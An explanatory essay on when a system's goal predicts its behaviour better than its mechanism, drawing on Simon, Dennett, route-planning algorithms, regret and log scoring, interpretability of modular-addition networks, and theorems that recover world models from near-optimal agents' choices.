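# Near-optimality: when a system's goal predicts its behaviour better than its mechanism

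## What does it mean to predict a system from its goal rather than its mechanism?

A near-optimal system makes choices that are almost as good as the best ones open to it. An observer can often predict what such a system will do without looking inside it. Goal-based prediction means working out a system's behaviour from its goal, options and surroundings, assuming it chooses well, while mechanistic prediction means working it out from a model of the system's internal parts and steps. *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon 1996) gives the example of a business firm. An economist who assumes only that the firm maximises profit can often say how its prices will change under a new sales tax, with almost no knowledge of how the firm makes decisions.

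Simon also argued that a well-adapted system's behaviour reflects its task, and reveals its mechanism only where performance falls short. If he is right, the goal should predict behaviour better than the mechanism does above some level of competence, and it would be useful to know roughly where that level lies. This matters in practice for AI because developers usually know what they trained a model to do, but no engineer can make sense of its billions of internal numbers by reading them, as Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) point out in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*.

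### One route planner, two forecasts

A route planner stores a road map with a travel time for each stretch of road, and returns a route when given a start and a destination. Predicting its behaviour from its goal means expecting it to return the fastest route. Anyone with the same map can find that route by any method, even by hand, and so predict the planner's answer.

This forecast requires the goal (least travel time), the options (the roads) and the travel times in the planner's own data. A forecaster can easily get the data wrong. If a bridge closed this morning but the planner's map still shows it open, a forecaster who uses the true state of the roads will mispredict a planner that is working perfectly. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) allows for this in his method of goal-based prediction, which he calls the intentional stance. The forecaster treats the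 system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of those beliefs.

The mechanistic forecast requires the program's code, and the program could use any of many methods. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) surveys dozens of them. Dijkstra's algorithm works outwards from the start, always turning next to the junction with the shortest travel time so far, until it reaches the destination. A* search ranks junctions by the time so far plus an estimate of the time remaining, which steers the search towards the destination. A compressed path database stores in advance the first road to take from every junction towards every other, then answers a request by looking up one road after another. Following any of these procedures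 step by step yields the route, along with things that can't be predicted from the goal alone, such as how many junctions the program examines and how long it takes to answer.

According to Bast and colleagues, all the state-of-the-art methods for road networks find provably exact shortest routes. The same goal-based prediction therefore works for all of them, except when several routes are equally fast, whereas someone predicting from the mechanism has to analyse each program separately.

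Knowing a route planner's code helps predict its behaviour when it fails to find the fastest route. A* search usually estimates the time still to go by dividing the straight-line distance by the highest speed possible on any road. That estimate is never too high, so the search finds the fastest route. Programmers can make the search faster by dividing by a lower speed, but Bast and colleagues warn that a correct answer is then no longer guaranteed. Suppose a back road leads straight to the destination in 11 minutes. Another road reaches a motorway junction in 4 minutes, and from there 12 kilometres of straight motorway at 120 km/h take 6 more, so the motorway route takes 10. The search always continues from the place with the lowest total of time so far and estimated time to go. With 120 km/h in the formula, the junction's total is 4 + 6 = 10, which is lower than the back road's 11, so the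 search finds the motorway route. With 90 km/h, the estimate at the junction rises to 8 minutes and its total to 12. The search then reaches the destination by the back road first and stops. The planner returns the slower route, an error that can be predicted from its code but not from its goal.

### Three rivals

"Better than a model of its mechanism" is an ambiguous standard, because a forecaster who doesn't use the goal has at least three alternatives. They can run an exact copy of the system, build a simplified model of its internals, or fit a behavioural model, which is a statistical model of the system's past behaviour that assumes nothing about its goal or internals.

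| Forecast | What the forecaster needs | What it gives | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the goal | Goal, options, surroundings, and the information the system has | The best action, or a few nearly equal ones | The system chooses badly, or the forecaster has the wrong goal |
| Exact copy | The whole system and its exact inputs | Everything the system does | Inputs or random draws differ |
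| Simplified internal model | An account of the main parts and steps | The action, typical errors, side effects such as running time | An omitted detail turns out to matter |
| Behavioural model | A record of past behaviour | The usual action in familiar situations | The situation is new |

An exact copy of a system, given the same inputs and random draws, always predicts it correctly, but running the copy takes as much computation as running the system and gives no understanding of it. Dennett discusses an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians able to predict human beings particle by particle. They could forecast the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days ahead without ever supposing that a stockbroker wants anything. Dennett replies that they would miss something real, because when a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, countless other finger movements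 or vocal vibrations would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. He also imagines a contest in which a Martian and a human predict what will follow a telephone call. A woman learns from the call that her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour, and asks him to buy wine. The human predicts from the call alone that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to calculate the whole drive, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles away.

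Copies can still be useful. Simon points out that a simulation can be informative even when its builder knows every premise, because the consequences of many interacting premises are hard to work out by hand, as in his example of weather forecasting. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly recommend running AI agents in simulated surroundings and watching what they do. They concede that this works only as well as the simulation resembles the conditions the agents will later meet.

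A simplified internal model is less accurate than a full copy of the system but easier to use. Dennett's alarm clock shows how the level of detail can vary. Almost anyone can predict when the clock will ring by looking at its face. A more exact prediction requires knowing how the gears work, but not what metal they are made of. The physics is needed only in unusual cases, such as predicting what the clock would do if it were filled with liquid helium. To predict that the faulty route planner will choose the back road, we only need to know that it searches as if no road were faster than 90 km/h, not how the rest of its code works.

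A behavioural model of the same planner might be a log of a year's requests, showing that it sent a commuter along the back road on 95 mornings out of 100. The log captures the planner's quirk without explaining it, and predicts the commuter's route better than the goal does. If a new motorway opens, the log has no data on it, but a goal-based forecaster only has to add the road to the map. How well the goal predicts behaviour in new situations is disputed, though. *grokking the intentional stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a goal-based model will predict well in unfamiliar conditions only with further assumptions about the system's internal architecture and the biases of its training. The motorway example partly supports this, because the goal-based forecast is reliable if the planner is exact but not if it has the 90 km/h quirk.

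Whether a system's goal predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives depends on the alternative. A prediction from the goal can never be more accurate than an exact copy of the system, so its only possible advantage is that it takes less effort. It is more accurate than a simplified model of the mechanism if the system's departures from the best action cause less error than the details missing from the model. The comparison with a model built from past behaviour depends mostly on how familiar the situation is and how long the record is.

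### How much a system loses, and how often

At each decision, an optimal system takes the action with the highest expected payoff, given the information it has. Regret is the expected payoff a system loses by not acting optimally, and a system is near-optimal if its regret is small. The payoff gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. The slip rate is the share of decisions in which the system does not take the best action.

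Suppose two planners each handle ten trips, with two possible routes per trip. For planner A, the slower route always takes one minute longer, so the payoff gap is one minute. Planner A returns the faster route nine times and the slower one once, so its slip rate is 10% and its regret is 0.1 minutes per trip. For planner B, the slower route always takes six seconds (0.1 minutes) longer, and planner B returns it every time. Its slip rate is 100%, but its regret is also 0.1 minutes per trip. If the trips take about ten minutes, both planners lose about 1% of the travel time, and most people would call both near-optimal. Yet the forecast "it will return the faster route" is right nine times in ten for planner A and never for planner B.

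A near-optimal system, then, may choose different actions from an optimal one. When the payoff gap between actions is zero, the goal doesn't help predict which one the system will choose. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every path is equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing the goal.

A small regret supports a forecast of how well things will turn out. For example, the prediction that planner B's route will take at most six seconds longer than the fastest one is right on every trip. Dennett similarly argues that a stock trader's exact purchases can't be predicted from the trader's goals, but that we can be very confident the trader will not buy shares in utilities today. I suspect much of the disagreement about whether goals predict behaviour arises because one side means actions and the other means outcomes.

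### Scoring a forecast

We can compare forecasters who give probabilities by their log score, which is the average logarithm of the probability each gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and all others score below 0. Some authors flip the sign, so that lower is better. Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.5 on each toss of a fair coin scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69, whichever way the coin lands.

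*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) applies its measure to a mouse that has cheese either to its left or to its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. A forecaster who gives "towards the cheese" a probability of 0.8 scores −0.22 when the mouse does so and −1.61 when it does not. The average is −0.50, which is better than the −0.69 from giving each direction a probability of 0.5. If the mouse always moved towards the cheese, a forecaster who was certain of it would score 0.

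The log score penalizes overconfidence heavily. A forecaster who gives the 80% mouse a 0.99 probability of turning correctly averages −0.93, worse than guessing, and one who is certain scores minus infinity at the first wrong turn. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the log score strictly proper because a forecaster gets the highest expected score only by stating the true probabilities. The forecasting site Metaculus uses logarithmic scores for its tournaments (*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, 2025).

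The two planners have exactly the same regret, but planner A is much easier to predict from its goal. A forecaster who gives the fastest route a probability of 0.9 on every trip gets an average score of −0.33 for planner A and −2.30 for planner B.

### Predicting without explaining

A prediction can be right without explaining how the behaviour comes about. The compressed path database answers a request by looking up the next road in a table. Nothing in that lookup represents "fastest", and the travel times were compared earlier, when someone built the table. Dijkstra's algorithm compares travel times as it runs. "It will give the fastest route" predicts both equally well, but it describes what happens inside the program during a request only for Dijkstra's algorithm.

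Dennett holds that ascribing goals and beliefs to a system is justified when doing so reliably predicts its behaviour. Anyone can choose whether to predict a system this way, but whether the method works on that system is an objective fact.

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much we can infer about a system's nature when its goal predicts its behaviour well. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes the usefulness of ascribing agency to AI systems as good evidence that they really are agents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about a system's real nature. Dennett's essay is closer to the stronger view, since it counts any system that the strategy predicts well as a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". But he distinguishes two empirical claims: that people's behaviour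 has a pattern that beliefs and desires describe, and that a matching pattern exists inside their brains. He thought the evidence for the first was overwhelming and the evidence for the second merely suggestive, and doubting the second gives no reason to doubt the first.

Some evidence suggests that a system's goal can be hard to find inside it. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about large models, because the networks were tiny, the tasks were artificial, and the classifier used only raw weights, whereas researchers studying large models usually examine the activity that an input produces. But the result illustrates that different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, which makes finding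 the goal inside a system harder than predicting behaviour from the goal.

A goal can predict a system's behaviour without explaining it, and its forecasts may then fail in new situations. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that reliably finds cheese although it registers only that it is after something yellow. In a grid where cheese is the only yellow thing, "it wants cheese" and "it heads for yellow" give the same forecasts and get the same log score. If a lemon is added, the forecasts differ, which could not be predicted from the earlier success of the cheese forecast.

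## Why would a well-adapted system show its task and hide its workings?

When Simon was looking for a scientific theory of administration around 1940, he ran into a difficulty that he compared to learning about an actor from a skilful performance, which teaches the audience about the part and very little about the person playing it. He later saw the same problem in economics. A perfectly rational buyer does whatever the circumstances call for, so watching one reveals the circumstances. Simon concluded that a science of such behaviour has to study where people fail to adapt perfectly, which he called the limits of rationality. *The Sciences of the Artificial* extends this conclusion to anything that suits its surroundings, whether designed or evolved.

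### The argument

Simon describes an adapted system by its goal, its task environment (the surroundings and options that determine which actions serve the goal) and its inner environment (its parts and their organisation). A clock's goal is to tell the time, and whether it succeeds depends on its construction and where it is used. A sundial is more useful in Phoenix than in Boston, and useless in an Arctic winter. A good mantelpiece clock may fail on a rolling ship.

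His argument rests on four premises:

1. A system achieves its goal when its inner environment suits its task environment.
2. Many different inner environments usually suit the same task environment.
3. The system is well adapted, so that in the situations it meets it does what serves its goal.
4. No real inner environment can do everything, so some tasks demand more than the system can deliver.

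As long as a system is well adapted, its behaviour follows from its goal and its task environment. Any other mechanism that suited the task would produce the same behaviour, so an observer can't tell from the behaviour which one the system uses. When the task demands more than the system can do, its behaviour also depends on whichever internal property limits its performance.

Many mechanisms can do the same job. Simon considers a device that has to count to a thousand. A wheel with a notch every third of a degree would work, since it has 1,080 positions, and so would ten on-off switches, which have 1,024 combinations. Someone who sees only the count can't tell which one the device uses. Likewise, a clock driven by a weight and one driven by a battery show the same time, and aeroplanes and birds both fly.

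The argument depends more on the assumption that the system is well adapted. Suppose the firm facing a sales tax sells 100 − p items at a price of p, and each item costs 20 to make. Its profit is (p − 20)(100 − p), which is highest at a price of 60. A tax of 10 per item raises the cost to 30 and the best price to 65. Now suppose the firm sets its price by tripling its cost. Before the tax, this rule also gives 60, so nobody watching the price could distinguish the firm from a profit-maximiser. After the tax, the rule gives 90, and profit is 600 instead of the possible 1,225. Although the firm's price was optimal before the tax, the firm was not adapted in the sense the argument requires, because its rule worked in only one set of circumstances.

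Simon thought the method often worked for firms, though he knew that real firms fall short of the textbook model and can only guess, for example, how sales respond to price. He thought it often worked for animals too. We can predict that many of the animals in a snowy landscape will be white, knowing only that they prey on one another, that they hunt or hide by sight, and that natural selection or something like it has adapted them.

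### What a failure reveals

Simon's example of a system whose behaviour takes the shape of its task is a motor controller from a 1919 patent. The motor drives a planing machine, whose bed slides back and forth under a cutting tool. At each end of the stroke, one of two projections on the bed pushes a lever that reverses the motor. The motor's rhythm therefore depends mainly on the distance between the projections, and an observer who recorded the rhythm would learn how long the stroke is.

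That holds while the motor can keep up. If the machine required faster reversals than the motor could make, the delay would depend on the motor's electrical and mechanical properties, and the observer could start to learn about the motor from the recording. Similarly, a bridge in normal use is just a flat surface for traffic, and only overloading it shows the strength of its materials.

Simon adds that a demanding task exposes only the internal properties that limit performance at that task. An overloaded bridge shows only how strong its weakest member is. When the route planner chose the back road over the faster motorway, the mistake revealed that it underestimated motorway speeds, but not how it stores its map. Each failure is evidence about one part of the mechanism, and a different kind of strain might expose another part. The same applies to the failures of AI systems that usually perform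 well.

Ties are an exception to the claim that only shortfalls show the mechanism. When two routes are equally fast, the planner's choice depends on some detail of its program, such as which route it reached first. Small differences in payoff have nearly the same effect, as with the planner that always returned a route six seconds slower than the best. The argument is therefore strongest where one action is clearly better than all the others.

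A system's running time can also give clues to its workings. Simon accepts that the speed of a computer's basic operations can rule out some kinds of slow component. How much an observer can learn about those workings therefore depends on how much of the system's behaviour they record.

### The ant on the beach

Simon imagines tracing an ant's path home across a beach. The path is irregular and hard to describe. The ant knows roughly where home is, but it can't foresee the obstacles, so it goes around each pebble and climbs each ridge at a slant as it comes to them. Another small creature with a home in the same place might follow much the same path. Simon concludes that the ant is a simple system, and that most of the complexity of its path comes from the beach.

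The ant makes a different point from the motor because it is not optimal. Simon says that it deals with obstacles only as it meets them, and that one could easily trap it in long detours. To forecast its path, we would need to know the beach, the location of its home and one internal limit, which is that it can't see far ahead. The ant therefore shows that a system's behaviour can be much more complicated than the system, but not that the goal is enough to predict the behaviour.

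Simon then proposes the same hypothesis about people, that human beings are quite simple as behaving systems and our behaviour looks complex mostly because our surroundings are. He restricts the claim to thinking, leaving out emotions and the rest of the body. He also counts the information stored in a person's memory as part of the environment to which the person adapts. This is a large concession, because it moves most of what distinguishes an expert from a beginner out of the inner environment, leaving only a small set of limits that learning cannot overcome.

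### Evidence from human thinking

Simon looked for these limits in laboratory tasks. One was a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit:

DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where D = 5.

Nine letters and nine digits remain, which gives 362,880 possible assignments. A person who checked one a minute for forty hours a week would need about three years to check them all. People do solve the puzzle, so they must search more selectively. One way is to assign digits column by column from the right and abandon each branch as soon as it produces a contradiction, which leaves 68 branches to examine.

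Reasoning removes almost all of the remaining search. Since D + D = 10, T is 0 and a 1 carries into the next column. That column adds L + L + 1, so R is odd. In the leftmost column, R is 5 plus G plus any carry, so R must be 7 or 9. In the second column from the left, O + E gives O, which is possible only if E is 0 or 9, and 0 is taken. So E is 9 and R is 7. Then A is 4, L is 8 and G is 1, which leaves six arrangements of the last three letters to try. The answer is 526485 + 197485 = 723970.

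Simon points out that once a solver has picked a strategy, the course of the search depends on the puzzle. People make mistakes because they forget which assignments they have tried and which assumptions they made provisionally. An observer might work out which strategy a person was using, and would learn something from the person's mistakes but almost nothing about neurons.

This supports Simon's claim that few internal limits show, but it also weakens the case for predicting people from their goals. Everyone who attempts the puzzle has the same goal, which predicts the final answer of anyone who succeeds. The steps depend on the person's strategy, which varies and which Simon attributes mostly to learning.

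In a second task, people saw cards that varied in features such as shape, colour and size, and had to discover which feature value defined a category. With four features of two values each, there are eight possible answers. Each card rules out about half of those remaining, so an ideal strategy needs about three cards. People with four seconds per card and no paper needed many more. Simon blamed the small capacity of short-term memory and the time it takes to move information into long-term memory. He predicted that people who had learned the ideal strategy could follow it without paper if they had twenty or thirty seconds per card, but said he had not run the experiment.

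Simon measured both limits in chunks. A chunk is a unit the person already knows, so the letters QUV make three chunks and the word CAT makes one. People can usually repeat back about seven digits, but they retain only about two if another task interrupts them. Fixing a new chunk in long-term memory takes about eight seconds. Simon calculated from Hermann Ebbinghaus's experiments, published in 1885, that Ebbinghaus needed ten to twelve seconds to learn each nonsense syllable. American students in the 1930s needed ten to fifteen. When experimenters showed the syllables for half as long, the students needed about twice as many repetitions, so the total time hardly changed. Simon claimed only that the time per chunk was constant to within a factor of about two.

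Chunks also explain the result of an experiment on chess players by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot and others. After seeing a position from a real game for a few seconds, masters could put 20 to 24 pieces back almost without error, while weak players could place hardly any. When the pieces were placed at random, masters did little better than weak players. This suggests that masters have ordinary memories but recognise larger familiar groups of pieces.

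The numbers have since changed. The figure of seven came from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. By 1996 Simon himself described the limit as the amount a person can rehearse in about two seconds, and he accepted that experts can add a detail to a pattern they already know in a second or two. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that people hold about four chunks when they can't rehearse or regroup the material. Ma, Husain and Bays (2014), in *Changing concepts of working memory*, reviewed evidence that people instead spread a fixed resource over everything they are trying to remember, so each additional item makes the others less precise.

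Simon's general point still holds after these revisions, because everyone in this debate agrees that memory has a tight limit that affects performance on many tasks. But the revisions suggest that errors are weaker evidence about mechanism than his bridge example implies. Psychologists have studied people's mistakes in memory tasks for more than a century and still disagree about whether the limit is a number of items or an amount of precision.

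### Two ways to add on a clock face

It is hard to check in people that different mechanisms produce the same behaviour, because nobody can read a person's algorithm directly. In 2023, researchers were able to check this in small neural networks doing modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to add on a clock with 113 positions. They then worked out its method from its weights and internal activity. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles, using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. They add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the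 position of 2. The network does this on several circles with different step sizes and gives the answer that fits them best overall.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that similar networks sometimes learn another method, which uses the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. The point halfway between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2 on the clock. The two methods produce equally accurate networks, and fairly small changes to the design or training settings can determine which one a network learns. The forecast "it will give the correct sum" is equally accurate for both.

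An observer who sees how a network scores each possible answer, and not only its final answer, can still tell which method it uses. When two numbers lie almost opposite each other on the circle, the halfway point is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. A network that uses halfway points gets a weak signal from that circle and has to rely on the others, so how strongly it favours the correct answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. This is much less true of a network that adds angles. However, the networks were tiny and every sum had exactly one correct answer, and both conditions favour Simon's argument.

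### Reading a model of the world from choices

The networks show that a well-performing system can hide how it works, but its behaviour may still reveal what it contains. Several theorems proved since 2024 show that an agent with low regret on enough different tasks must contain a model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision after something in its environment has changed. They assume that the agent knows what has changed, that its regret stays below some bound under a very large set of such changes, and that its decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that matter for its payoff. Except in finely balanced environments, an observer who knows the payoffs can then use the agent's decisions to recover an approximate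 causal model of everything that influences its payoff. A causal model says which variables influence which others and by how much, so it predicts the effects of interfering with them. The recovered model is exact if the agent is optimal. For small regret, the worst-case error grows in proportion to the regret, and the model may miss weak causal links.

Suppose a shopkeeper stocks either umbrellas or sunglasses each day, and earns 1 if the choice suits the weather and 0 if not. To recover the chance of rain that the shopkeeper's decisions imply, we force dry weather with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. The shopkeeper knows q. We raise q from zero until the shopkeeper switches from umbrellas to sunglasses. An optimal shopkeeper switches when the overall chance of rain falls to one half. If that happens at q = 0.375, the natural chance of rain p satisfies (1 − 0.375) ×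 p = 0.5, so p is 0.8.

A shopkeeper who tolerates a regret of 0.05 may switch at any overall chance between 0.475 and 0.525, so our estimate could be anywhere from about 0.76 to 0.84. We can find causes in a similar way. If forcing the air pressure down changes the point at which the shopkeeper switches, then pressure influences rain. Richens and Everitt give firms as an example of the agents they mean, since a firm sets prices to maximise profit and changes them when supply and demand change. Simon's economist predicts the firm's prices from the market, while this theorem lets us infer the market from the firm's prices.

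*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to agents that act over many steps. The environment has a finite number of states, and the current state and the action determine the probability of each next state. The agent sees the state completely, can get from any state to any other, and always acts the same way given the same goal and history. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, and its depth is the number of subgoals. The agent's failure rate δ is a form of regret relative to the best possible result, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as an optimal agent would on every goal up to depth n.

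The observer recovers the model by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 70% of the time. The observer lets it choose between two switches before it makes ten attempts. If it presses the red switch, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it presses the green switch, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. Green is the better bet for small k, and red is better for large k. An optimal robot changes to red at k = 7, because the chance of seven or fewer openings is 62% and the chance of six or fewer is only 35%. The observer subtracts a half from 7 and divides by ten to estimate the probability at 0.65. With more attempts, the estimate gets closer to 0.7.

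A worse robot gives a less precise estimate. With a failure rate of 0.5, the robot may take a bet that is half as likely to succeed as the better bet. It could then switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate lies between 0.55 and 0.75.

In general, Richens and colleagues show that the error in recovering a probability p is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.5, this gives the following bounds.

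| Failure rate δ | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal one must still contain an accurate model of its environment, if it reaches that rate on every goal with a thousand subgoals. This is because many of its choices are between options with very different chances of success. If one option has a 95% chance and the other 5%, an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 relative to optimal still can't choose the worse one, since 5% is less than a tenth of 95%. When the failure rate δ is small and the number of subgoals n is large, a sharper estimate applies, with an error that shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

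Richens and colleagues prove, however, that the choices of an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes reveal nothing useful about the probabilities of those outcomes, even if the agent is perfect. For a single step, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, so the same choices can be optimal whatever the probabilities are.

Requiring the agent to reach some standard on every goal is unrealistic, so Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on an agent they trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Because the agent failed completely on some goals, the theorem gave no guarantee, but the recovered model was still accurate on average. It improved as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

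Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst case with an average over tasks and allows the agent to choose at random. He starts with a formula for a single bet on an event or its opposite. If the event's probability differs from one half by m, and the agent bets wrongly with probability w, then its regret as a proportion of the best result is w × 4m / (1 + 2m). For an event with probability 0.8, a regret of 0.03 means that the agent bets wrongly 4% of the time. For an event with probability 0.52, the same regret allows 39% wrong bets. Small regret therefore tightly constrains the agent's choices only when the difference in payoff between the two bets is large.

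His results also cover agents that can't see the whole state of their environment. For these agents, a single bet shows only whether their choices imply a probability above or below one half. To recover the probability itself, the observer must offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known chances, and see where its preference changes. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ, the mean squared error is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). Ten lotteries and a regret of 0.01 give a typical error of up to 0.15, but a single lottery gives up to 0.5 even with no regret, which is too large to be useful.

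Nayebi also proves that when two histories lead to the same view of the world but call for opposite bets, an agent must remember the difference to have low regret on those bets. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories has to bet badly after at least one of them.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) shows that a less general agent is enough for these results, because the proof needs only goals built from two different subgoals. But *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent falls below the required standard on a set of goals, one can construct a different model of the environment in which the same behaviour would meet the standard. The behaviour therefore doesn't determine which model is right.

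### Do these theorems refute Simon?

The theorems mostly support Simon's claim that a well-adapted system's behaviour reflects its task environment, and they make it precise for one class of systems. The observer recovers facts about the environment, such as how often the door opens or what causes rain. The route planners described earlier both return exact answers, but one searches the map afresh and the other looks up each turn in a table. Someone who questioned both would learn the same facts about the roads but not which planner used the table.

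The theorems do contradict the stronger claim that good behaviour reveals nothing about what is inside an agent. If an agent's choices determine a model of its environment, then the information in that model must be somewhere in the agent. This may not count against Simon, because he treated stored information as part of the environment, which puts a learned model outside his inner environment by definition. That convention works reasonably well for a person with notes and a trained memory. It is harder to apply to a neural network, whose weights both store what it has learned and determine how it processes new inputs.

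"Contains a world model" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that the agent's policy encodes the model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their theorem applies to any agent that performs well enough, including an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history. Such a table would contain a world model in their sense although nothing in it simulates the world. Researchers who examine a capable network's internal activity can conclude from the theorem that the information is there, but not what form it takes.

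Nayebi comes closest to a conclusion about internal organisation. He proves that if two agents' regret shrinks towards zero on the same tasks, and neither remembers any distinction that the tasks don't require, then their memory states correspond one to one. The result depends heavily on the second condition, which good performance doesn't guarantee, since an agent can remember useless details without performing worse. Even when the condition holds, the theorem covers only which situations the agents tell apart. Two agents could distinguish the same situations and still process them by different algorithms.

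Richens and colleagues mention in passing a variation that may be the most useful result for someone forecasting a system from its goal. If an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own, mistaken model of the world, the same procedure recovers that model. For the route planner whose map still shows the closed bridge as open, it would recover the outdated map, which a forecaster could use to predict the planner's next route.

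This works only if the error is in the map. The planner that underestimates motorway speeds has a correct map and a faulty search. An observer who assumed a perfect search would infer that the back road was at least as fast as the motorway, and would mispredict trips on which the faulty search finds the best route. A wrong belief and a bad method can produce the same mistake, so an observer needs further evidence, from other trips or from the code, to tell them apart.

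## How can one test whether a goal predicts a system, and which goal?

If we assume that the route planner's goal is the fastest route, its mistakes could come from an outdated map or a faulty search. But a forecaster often doesn't know a system's goal. With only a record of what the system did, the forecaster has to find out whether any goal predicts its behaviour well, and then which one. Two formal tests address the first question, and they differ mainly in what they compare the goal with.

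### A goal against a rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare a goal with an input-output rule, which gives the system's next action directly from what it has seen and done so far. They start from three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws give the curve of a stone's fall, while the description "it wants to reach the ground" does not. For a thermostat, one can say about equally briefly that it starts heating when the temperature drops below the setting or that it tries to keep the room near the setting. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, contains a network that proposes strong moves without searching ahead. Describing that network as a rule takes an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

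Their test turns this comparison into a probability. The observer considers two hypotheses, that the system is a "device" following some input-output rule and that it is an "agent" pursuing some goal, and gives each a probability of one half. The observer then works out how probable each hypothesis made the observed behaviour, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / ( P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device) ).

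The agent hypothesis is an average over every goal on a list, and the device hypothesis is an average over every rule of a certain kind. A family of rules that could fit any behaviour therefore gains little from its flexibility, because its probability is spread over all the behaviours it could fit.

In the experiments, a triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. For a device, the next move depends only on the last move and on what lies directly ahead, which is a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons. That makes 4 × 6 = 24 contexts and about 3 × 10¹⁴ rules without randomness. Orseau and colleagues also allow random rules, and treat all ways of dividing the probability among the four moves in a context as equally likely at the outset. If the triangle has been in a context n times and made the four moves n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times,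 the device hypothesis gives those moves a probability of

3! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! / (n + 3)!

and the probability of the whole path is the product of these terms over all contexts.

An agent has one of four goals, each with a prior probability of one quarter: reaching the red, green, blue or magenta balloon. It is mostly optimal. It takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the others at random, and every value of ε between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. If exactly one move is best at every step, and the triangle makes it k times out of T, the probability of the path given that goal is

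(1/3)^(T − k) / ( (T + 1) × C(T, k) ),

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k moves out of T.

In both formulas, the observer learns from the path as it unfolds. Suppose the triangle moves right ten times along an empty corridor, towards the red balloon and away from the other three. The device hypothesis gives the first move a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6 and the tenth 10/13, because each repetition is evidence that the rule in this context is "go right". The product is 1/286. If the goal is the red balloon, the probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 10/11, and their product is 1/11. Multiplying by the goal's prior of one quarter gives 1/44. The odds that the triangle is an agent are therefore 286 to 44, or 6.5 to 1.

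The corridor now ends at a wall, the shortest way to the balloon is up, and the triangle moves up. It had never met a wall after moving right, so the device hypothesis gives this move a probability of only 1/4. The goal hypothesis gives it 11/12, which raises the odds in favour of the goal to about 24 to 1. The goal predicts better because the observer has to learn only the triangle's reliability, a single number that carries over to new contexts, whereas a rule has to be learned again in each one.

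Orseau and colleagues ran the test on six paths. The scores below are log scores added up over the whole path.

| Path | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 moves | −18.0 | −37.5 | close to 0 |
| Follows the walls | −20.1 | −45.6 | close to 0 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | −18.2 | −11.3 | 0.999 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 moves instead of 36 | −83.5 | −72.0 | close to 1 |
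| Heads for the magenta balloon, then for the green one | −64.5 | −30.3 | close to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 moves | −141.6 | −144.1 | 0.08 |

The path to the blue balloon is nearly twice as long as necessary, yet the goal still predicts it better than the rules do. A system can therefore be far from optimal and still be easier to predict from its goal, if the alternative predicts poorly enough. The agent score for the fifth path also assumes that an agent may change its goal, with a probability that shrinks as the path gets longer. Without this assumption, the agent hypothesis scores −92.1, and the triangle looks like a device.

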